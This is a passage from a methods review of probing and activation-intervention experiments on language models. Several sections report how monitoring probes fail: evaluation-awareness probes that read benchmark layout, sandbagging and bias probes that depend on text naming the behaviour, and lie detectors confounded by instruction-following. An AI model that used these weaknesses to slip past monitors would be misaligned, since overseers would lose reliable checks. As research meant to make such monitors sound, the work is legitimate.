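The result for correctness doesn't hold generally. On two other sets of questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best prompt-based classifier by 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. When Kazei applied a Llama probe trained on one set of questions to another, it kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing the more common outcome. Kazei did not group the splits by template, so questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1998?" could appear in both the training and test sets with different years. He expects this to help the prompt-based classifiers at least as much as the probe.

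Another language model can serve as a baseline too. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, had eight models choose which words were most related to a given word, then tested whether the choices predicted how similar words were in the same model's activations. Predictions from word vectors, an older language model called BERT and the activations of the other seven models had a mean R-squared of 0.569 on new words. Adding the model's own choices raised it by only about 0.02. The choices seemed much more informative on their own, with an average correlation of 0.43, but most of that information is common to many language models.

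*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing the trained model with a copy whose weights are random. This is a useful minimum, but a random network hasn't learned that Chad is in Africa, so a probe on the trained model could beat it by reading the continent and not the model's estimate. Embeddings trained on text are a more demanding baseline because they can encode such facts. The larger text encoder mattered in the preference experiments for the same reason.

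### Controls for a cross-pattern test

The experimenter should fit a text baseline to the same targets as the probe, the model's answers under pattern A rather than the true values, and score both against the model's answers under pattern B on the same test items. For people and places, a vector for the identified entity is a fairer comparison than an average of the vectors for the words in its name. The probe's gain over this baseline is more informative than its raw score.

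For group-wise splits, the experimenter should choose groups that exist independently of the target, such as continents for life expectancy or professions for birth years. Centuries are a poor choice for birth years because they are just ranges of the target. Reporting how well the model's answers under the two patterns agree within each group also helps. If they don't agree on the order of African countries, a probe trained on one pattern can't be expected to predict the order under the other.

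The most direct control uses items where the model's answer differs from both the true value and the group average. For example, the model might put a country's life expectancy at 74 under both patterns when the true value is 65 and the continent's average is 64. A readout near 74 follows the model's answer, while one near 64 or 65 follows facts about the country.

A good way to score this is to predict B's answers from the truth, the group average and the text baseline, then check whether adding the readout improves the predictions on new items. This is safer than subtracting the truth from both the readout and the answer and correlating the differences, because if the model's answers are too close to the average, as guesses often are, even a constant readout would produce a positive correlation. Obscure statistics like those in Buckmann and colleagues' study would supply many suitable items,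 provided the model's answers vary enough to predict.

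## Could the prompt format or the analysis produce the transfer?

In many cross-pattern tests, format can't explain why one item scores higher than another. "When was X born?" has the same wording for everyone, so the wording can't help a probe rank people by birth year. Format becomes a problem when it varies with the quantity the probe should decode. This happens most easily when the prompt sets the label, for example by telling the model to lie.

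The prompt format can also produce transfer with ordinary items. If two multiple-choice patterns list each question's options in the same order, a probe that only detects whether the model is about to answer "B" will transfer well between them, even if it decodes nothing about the subject of the questions. Shuffling the options separately under each pattern removes this cue.

### Benchmark layout or evaluation?

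Probes for "evaluation awareness", the kind Noël studied, are meant to detect whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers often train them to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chatbot requests. But benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, and a probe could learn to detect the layout instead.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format of prompts independently of whether they came from evaluation or deployment. The evaluation prompts were standard benchmark questions and the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. The deployment prompts were requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and versions of those requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts that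 two probes classified as evaluation, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe was trained on only the prompt types in the first and last rows, and the paired probe on all four.

| Prompts | Context | Layout | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
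| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Original ShareGPT requests | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe's classifications followed the layout in every row. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova chose ShareGPT requests that matched the benchmark questions in length. A formal tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the requests as evaluation when the language model rewrote them in academic prose without a benchmark layout.

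The paired probe's success is less convincing. It classified every opening line from the MuTual dialogues as evaluation, although such lines contain little to suggest a test, so it may have learned to recognise text from MuTual. Devbunova's main test can't rule this out because its new prompts came from the same four sources. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that researchers use for safety tests, the paired probe classified nothing as evaluation. The study is good evidence that the standard probe detects layout, but weak evidence that training on mixed layouts produces a probe that detects evaluation.

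Noël reached a similar conclusion with a different method. A direction built to contain no information about evaluation still recovered much of the separation that earlier studies reported.

### Text that states the answer

A prompt can also state outright what the probe is supposed to infer. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examined probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. The model's instructions or its written reasoning often mentioned the behaviour. Filtering out those mentions lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

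Filtering might also discard the tokens where the model represents the behaviour most clearly. The study therefore trained models to show these behaviours without ever mentioning them. On these models, AUROC fell from 0.89 in the unfiltered tests to 0.51 for sandbagging, and from 0.74 to 0.58 for bias. Part of the drop could come from the extra training, but 0.51 is hardly better than chance.

Two prompts in a cross-pattern test can share a statement as well as a feature. If one prompt tells the model to fail on purpose and another tells it to hide its ability, a probe may transfer between them because both prompts mention deliberate underperformance.

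Even when telltale words distinguish the texts, though, a probe may not rely on them. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used 1,036 sets of matched stories about opposed concepts, and a classifier given only the words separated the stories with a median AUROC of 0.986. Yet in most of the ten pairs tested, masking the most distinctive words left the concept's direction largely unchanged.

In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing predictive words cut the AUROC of probes for malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. The study attributes this drop to the probes' reliance on surface cues. But a probe that had only lost its cue should score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probe's ranking was mostly reversed, so removing the words must have introduced a new difference between the two classes or exposed an existing one.

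### When format and label coincide completely

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined claims that models represent different types of reasoning separately. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which stood for deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy.

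Each type came from a single benchmark, so a probe that recognised the benchmark would score as well as one that recognised the type. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove from the activations whatever the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. A new probe then scored 33.5%, about chance for three types, and they concluded that format explained all of the separation between types.

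Because benchmark and reasoning type coincide, the regression would have produced this result even if the model represented the types perfectly. Regressing out benchmark identity subtracts each benchmark's average activation. The three groups then have the same average, and a linear probe has almost nothing left to use. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and suggest controlling only for option count and length in future work. Their design does show that 100% accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations. It also shows that the number of options isn't essential, because the probe remained nearly perfect on the two benchmarks with four options each.

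Subtracting the effect of format is safer when an experimenter has varied format independently of what is being measured. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, studied a model that scores code. It scored correct code above buggy code 50.7% of the time when only the buggy version had comments, and 61.5% when only the correct version did. Subtracting the part of the score that surface features predicted reduced this gap from 10.8 points to 3.7 and barely changed the margin between correct and buggy code. In ordinary datasets, where surface features and quality were correlated, the same procedure improved agreement with human labels on examples where surface features were misleading, but lowered agreement overall.

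### Matched negatives and crossed designs

A matched-format negative keeps the layout and length of a positive example but changes the property of interest. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used such examples to test probes for harmful requests. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content while preserving the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". One probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from another dataset, had been 99.5% accurate, but it classified only 20.6% of the altered requests as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased them to remove the original phrasing, this rose to 96.0%. The harmless requests in training had looked so different from the harmful ones that the probe could tell them apart without detecting harmful content.

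Matching works in training too. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote messages in which someone shares a thing they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either praise or criticism. Both versions ended with the same words, so only the opening revealed what the person wanted. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each opening and tested each probe on a phrasing it had not seen. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24, while a classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48. When the openings contained words that gave the label away, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer tested, so a high score in the earliest layers suggests that the probe may be relying on such words.

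Activations at the identical ending can carry information from the opening, so the shared ending offers less protection than it seems to. The held-out phrasings are the main safeguard. A text encoder would be a harder baseline to beat than word counts.

A crossed design includes every combination of the property and the possible confound. Kwon worried that the probe might detect warmth, because people tend to speak warmly about things they want praised. So Kwon wrote both warm and neutral messages for each value of the property. Probes trained on the warm messages scored between 0.63 and 0.83 on the neutral ones, compared with 1.00 within either group. Some of the signal therefore remains when warmth changes, but testing only within one group would not have revealed the drop.

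Reversing a correlation is more revealing still. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected true answers from models acting as ordinary assistants and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The instructions alone gave away which answers were false. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the character's instructions, where the false answer is the more likely one and the one that follows the instructions. These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

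| What the probe trained on | Separate instructions | Same instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The third probe, trained on replies that shared a prompt, kept its accuracy. But it failed a different test, in which the model was told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The probe scored 0.032, so it almost always ranked the wrong answer as the true one because that answer followed the instruction. The last probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid this mistake, scored 1.000.

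A probe can pass several such tests and still be confounded. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on tests for three confounds, including compliance, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions. Some other confound must have affected that score.

### Probe capacity and control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can succeed by memorising. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by recognising individual words.

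A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. Hewitt and Liang call this 26.0-point difference the probe's selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its extra flexibility barely improved accuracy on the real task but made memorisation much easier.

This control works because the same words appear in both training and test data. If a cross-pattern test keeps its training and test items separate, a probe can't predict a random number assigned to a new person, so R-squared should be about zero or slightly negative. A clearly positive score would suggest that items or near-duplicates had leaked across the split.

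An experimenter can test for subtler cues by tying the control labels to something that training and test items share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other relationship between activations and labels. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An equivalent control for birth years would shuffle the years among people in the same profession.

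*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random tags in control tasks make them quite unlike natural language, and that pure memorisation is the best strategy for them. Selectivity is therefore best treated as a check on the probe, not as a measure of how much the language model represents.

### Choosing the layer

Suppose an experimenter correlates the readouts with pattern B's answers at each of a model's 32 layers and reports the highest correlation. With 40 test items and no real relation, each correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√39, or about 0.16. The largest of 32 independent values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer's correlation would average about 0.33.

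Real layers aren't independent, because each builds on the one before. If the 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the best would average about 0.23. Trying several token positions at each layer raises that average again. With 1,000 test items, the best of 32 independent layers would average only about 0.07.

Scientists call this circular analysis or double dipping because the same data are used to choose the result and to test it, as *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) found that choosing the layer by its test score raised the best score of models of electrical brain activity by 0.034 on average and 0.191 at most. The effect was smaller in *Character Information in Language Models*, where Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 language models for facts about spelling.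 With 800 examples per task and 12 layers, it was between 0.001 and 0.019.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose layers by how well probes transferred between domains. This favours layers where transfer looks best, so a fair estimate of transfer requires domains that were not used to choose the layers. Acharya and colleagues avoided this bias by using only the other folds to choose the layer for each test fold.

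Choosing the layer on pattern A's data alone has a drawback, because surface cues may be enough to separate the training examples. This method would have selected layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, but they used a separate set of role-play examples and chose layers 22 and 36. A cross-pattern study could similarly choose its layer with a third prompt pattern that it uses for nothing else.

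If there are too few items to set some aside, the experimenter can repeatedly shuffle B's answers among the items, rerun the entire search over layers, and record the best score. The best score from the unshuffled answers should exceed nearly all of these. This comparison accounts for the similarity between layers.

### Answers that drop out

Language models sometimes refuse to answer, or give replies that the experimenter's code can't parse. Dropping these items changes the mix of items being scored. Suppose a probe's readouts predict B's answers 90% of the time for famous people and 60% for obscure ones, with equal numbers of each. The overall figure is 75%. If the model answers every question about the famous people but refuses four in five about the obscure ones, the figure for the remaining items is 85%, even though the probe hasn't changed.

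Dropping wrong answers, as El-Shangiti and colleagues did, can distort the results more. Suppose a model guesses independently on two differently worded yes-or-no questions about the same fact. Its answers agree half the time. If only the items it got right under both wordings are kept, its answers always agree, because both match the truth. A probe that picks up true facts would then predict the second set of answers perfectly, even though the model was only guessing.

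Sahoo and colleagues studied the activations only for questions that the model answered correctly. This filter kept 73.2% of the deductive questions, 93.6% of the inductive ones and 91.2% of the abductive ones. The remaining deductive questions were presumably easier than the full set, so the comparison between types partly reflected which questions were kept.

Experimenters should report how many items each pattern loses and give the score with and without wrong answers. They can also avoid unreadable replies by taking the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Acharya and colleagues did this for letters, digits and yes-or-no answers, but found it unreliable when the prompt contained no worked examples, because larger models tended to continue the sentence instead of answering. An answer chosen this way may not be one the model would have given.

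### Tokens and averaging

The truth probes that changed direction after "Answer:" showed that a probe's result can depend on where it reads. The result can also depend on whether the probe reads one token or an average over several. In Acharya and colleagues' study, probes for a word's last letter beat the baseline by 31 percentage points when they read the word's final token, but by only 18 when they read the average over all its tokens. Averaging worked better for the first letter.

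Averaging a probe's readout over a reply's tokens also makes it depend on the reply's length. Suppose the readout is 10 on one token and 0 on the others. The average is 2 for a five-token reply and 0.2 for a 50-token reply. The averages would then be much smaller under a prompt that elicits long replies. If false answers also tend to be longer than true ones under both patterns, the averages could separate true from false by length alone, and the probe would appear to transfer.

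An average over a whole reply also includes any words that state the behaviour, so text leakage can occur even when the prompt is clean. The experimenter should fix the tokens and the averaging rule before looking at B's answers, use the same rule under both patterns, and report results for at least one alternative.

The table lists the main confounds, including facts about the items themselves, with a control for each.

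| Confound | How it can raise the score | Control that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, length or answer options | The same cue goes with the label under both patterns | Matched-format negatives; crossed designs; options shuffled separately |
| Text that states the label | Both prompts mention the property | Filter out the text; hold out whole phrasings |
| Following instructions | The true answer is usually also the compliant one | Test items where the two conflict |
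| Facts about the item or its group | A name carries the same associations under every pattern | Text baselines; scores within groups; held-out groups |
| Memorised items | The same item appears in training under A and in testing under B | One split for all patterns; random labels for each item |
| Choice of layer | The best of many scores is high by chance | Choose on separate data; repeat the search with shuffled answers |
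| Dropped answers | Easy items remain, or only items where both answers match the truth | Report the losses; score with and without wrong answers |
| Choice of tokens | The average includes telltale words or varies with length | Fix the rule in advance; compare another position or window |

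## Does the model use the feature that transfers?

A probe can succeed under two prompts without decoding anything the model's answers depend on. For instance, a probe for a person's birthplace could transfer perfectly between two questions about that person's age. This can happen even when the question is about the decoded property. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe for the direction of cause and effect transferred from one dataset to another, but the models' yes-or-no answers did not express that direction. To find out what an answer depends on, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

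### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by deleting information from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from the activations, then deleted the directions the classifier used. They repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Before any deletion, its accuracy was 94%, which is high because the input included the word itself.

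| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

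Probes could find the start and end of phrases fairly well, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions when it could see the word. When the researchers hid the word, so that BERT had to work it out from context, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

The results for grammatical role are less secure because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For grammatical role and the finer parts of speech, random deletions did more damage than the targeted ones. They then tried a more precise method that deletes only one direction per class. Accuracy fell to 79.5% for grammatical role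 and 65.4% for the finer parts of speech, while random deletions left it at about 94%. BERT seems to use both properties, but it depends on them less than it appeared to in the original experiment.

A removal test can also miss a feature that the model uses if the model has a second copy of the information. For example, deleting Gilg and colleagues' preference direction barely changed Gemma's choices, although adding it changed them greatly.

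### Testing pattern A's direction under pattern B

A cross-pattern intervention finds a direction under one prompt and changes activations along it under another. For birth years, it could work like this:

1. Fit a probe on "When was X born?" and rescale its weights to length 1. Call this direction u.
2. Run the model on "Was X born before Y?" and add αu to the activation at the end of X's name, at the probe's layer. A positive α should move X's birth later.
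3. Count how many answers change from "yes" to "no", and how many change the other way.
4. Repeat with "Was X born after Y?", where the changes should reverse. If they don't, the edit may simply favour the word "no".
5. Repeat with many random directions of the same length, and with a direction fitted on the comparison question itself.

The last step provides a scale. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, calculate

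recovery = (effect of A's direction − random effect) / (effect of B's own direction − random effect)

If A's direction flips 50% of the answers, B's own flips 60% and random directions flip 10%, the recovery is 0.8.

Many published interventions are tested only on the prompt pattern used to find the direction. El-Shangiti and colleagues' birth-year edits, for instance, used directions fitted on the comparison questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut the share of questions it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%, but the direction came from the same answer-or-decline prompts.

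Adding a large multiple of u can push an activation outside its normal range. A gentler edit swaps a value between two people, x and x′:

h_B(x) + (u·h_B(x′) − u·h_B(x))u

This gives x the same position along u as x′ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It tests whether ordinary differences along u affect the answer, which is closer to testing whether the model uses the feature than checking whether a large shift along u can change the answer.

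One random direction isn't enough of a control, because results can vary widely between draws. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), three random directions at the same layer flipped from 2% to 57% of answers. Random directions are also too weak a control for swaps, because two prompts' activations hardly differ along most of them, so swapping changes little. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) built stronger controls from differences between real activations, after subtracting the component along the direction they were testing.

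The angle between two directions cannot replace the experiment either. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measured 1,176 cases in which a steering direction for one behaviour might affect another. The cosine similarity between the two directions had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect.

| A's direction under B | B's own direction under B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Large effect | The same direction can influence both answers, which supports a shared feature |
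| Little effect | Large effect | B's answers depend on something that A's direction mostly misses |
| Little effect | Little effect | Inconclusive: the layer may be wrong, or the model may use several directions or a backup copy |
| Large effect | Little effect | B's probe may be poor, or A's direction may change the answer by an unusual route |

### Effects by an unusual route

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and only the second affects later layers, but two prompts differ only in the first, by 10. Copying the whole activation from one prompt to the other therefore leaves the answer unchanged. Copying only the component along the diagonal between the two coordinates adds 5 to each, and the change in the second may change the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this mechanism and calls the second coordinate "dormant".

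Copying the whole activation is a useful check because it transfers only differences that the model itself produced. Cheng and Kriegeskorte used the same kind of reference to judge their mapped activations. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that for small changes the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has the opposite effect. In the example, the other diagonal adds 5 to the first coordinate and subtracts 5 from the second, which cancels the first edit.

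Tanyel and Ayvaz observed this with movie reviews. They trained a direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and swapping only the activation's component along it moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. They trace most of this kind of excess to the training objective, which rewards a larger effect. When they trained for the natural effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

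A probe fitted to predict birth years isn't trained to change the model's answers, so it should be less prone to this problem, though it could still include a dormant component by accident. An effect larger than the whole activation's suggests an artificial route but doesn't prove one, since the model may really combine two opposing influences. Researchers dispute whether dormant directions explain the case that first drew attention to the problem.

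### When only the wording changes

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that make small language models too confident in wrong answers. They considered attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A model answered a factual question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a copy of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They kept the cases where this substitution sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings over low ones.

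They then scored every connection between components. Each score is the change in the sending component's output between the two versions, multiplied by how sensitive the rating preference is to the receiving component's input. They averaged that sensitivity over five points between the versions, then ranked each component by the total score of its connections.

For Qwen2.5-3B on one set of questions, three rewordings of the confidence prompt shared eight, seven and six of their top ten components with the original prompt. The model has 612 heads and feed-forward layers, so two random sets of ten would share fewer than one on average. A stricter baseline is the circuit that the same method finds for recalling the fact, which shares only about three of its top ten components with the confidence circuit.

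Adjusting the outputs of the top ten components reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.49 to 0.11 on these questions, so the components do affect stated confidence. But the rewording test repeated only the search, not the adjustment. A component's output is also a long vector, so the same component could write different information under two prompts. The overlap is therefore better evidence for shared components than for a shared direction.

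Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) did edit activations under several wordings in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, the older study of relations between things. When GPT-J, an open model from 2021, completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns an activation s for Miles Davis into an activation o that produces "trumpet". For many relations, they could approximate this step with a linear map, Ws + b. They calculated W by averaging the model's derivatives over eight examples.

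The inverse of the map gives an edit that should change the model's answer. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they added W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the activation for Miles Davis, where o is the output activation for him and o′ is the one for a guitarist. W⁻¹ here is an approximate inverse that leaves out noisy directions. The causality score is the share of such edits that make the intended word the model's top answer.

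For a country's capital, causality was 0.94 under three templates and 0.92 under "What is the capital of {}? It is the city of". The dataset contained only 24 countries, and each trial used eight of them as examples. More importantly, the researchers estimated a new map for each template and didn't test whether a map from one would work under another. Similar causality across templates also doesn't imply strong control, since for people's occupations it stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 across three templates.

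### When the format or task changes

Switching from open questions to multiple choice is a bigger change. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as a word and its opposite, in both formats and in more than one language. They ranked attention heads by how much each head's output helped the model answer, and separately by how consistently it reflected the relation across formats. In each of four models, at most four heads were in the top twenty of both rankings.

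They then summed the outputs of the top heads in each list and added the result to Llama 3.1 70B's activations on a new prompt. Without the edit, the model tended to translate "salty" into French. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers tried to steer the model towards giving the opposite of "salty" instead.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Heads that most affect answers | Heads most consistent across formats |
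|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | A French word fragment, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The first set of heads carried both the relation and the format. The second set transferred better but usually had a smaller effect than the first when the formats matched. Similarly, a probe that transfers well could be reading a representation that contributes little to the model's usual answers.

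Juan and colleagues varied the arithmetic operation and whether the problems were shown as text or images. In Gemma 4 12B, they learned 22 directions along which swapping two activations swapped the model's answers. Directions learned from addition recovered an average of 77% of the effect for subtraction, and vice versa, when both problems were text or both were images. For the same operation, recovery between text and images was only 53%. Fitting a rotation and a change of scale between the text and image directions raised this to 91% on new problems.

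A shared direction for the next digit could explain some of this, since 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 both produce 52. The researchers therefore separated nine directions tied to the next digit from the other 13. When two answers had the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping the 13 kept the first digit and changed the second to match in 78% of cases. The activations evidently contain more of the answer than its next digit. But the researchers made these edits just before the model answered, so they tested whether it represents the results of addition and subtraction in the same form, not whether it calculates them in the same way.

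In Shih and colleagues' study, the questions changed more and the directions transferred worse. Each prompt contained a false claim, stated either with authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or as an unverified rumour, followed by a question about the true fact. Models followed the claim more often when it sounded authoritative. The researchers found separate authority directions in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about colours and questions about what objects are made of. They then swapped the values along these directions between the high- and low-authority versions of each prompt, at eight layers.

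| Source of the direction | Effect on colour questions | Effect on material questions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour questions | 74% | 9% |
| Material questions | 21% | 57% |

Each percentage adds the effects of swapping in both directions, relative to the natural difference between the two versions, so complete control would score 200%. On material questions, the colour direction barely beat the strongest control, which scored 4%, while the material direction clearly beat its controls on colour questions. The 74% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tested the colour direction on the same objects they had used to find it.

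Decoding did not reveal such a problem in a related experiment on facts about countries and US states. Authority directions from either set separated high- from low-authority prompts in the other with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Yet swapping values along these directions changed how often the model followed the claim by at most 1.4 percentage points when transferring one way and 3.8 the other, compared with natural differences of 45 and 49 points. The swaps edited one layer at a time. Single-layer edits also had less effect within the colour task, so they may explain part of the shortfall.

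The values transferred much better than the directions. Shih and colleagues inserted values from colour prompts along the material direction, and the effect on material questions was 68%, at least as large as with values from material prompts. Scrambling which values came from high-authority prompts reduced the effect to 8%. Juan and colleagues' rotation similarly inserted differences from one kind of problem along the other kind's directions. In the authority experiment, though, the average value for all high- or low-authority colour prompts worked as well as values from individual prompts. The model may therefore need only a high or low value along the material direction, which is a much weaker form of sharing than a common estimate for each item.
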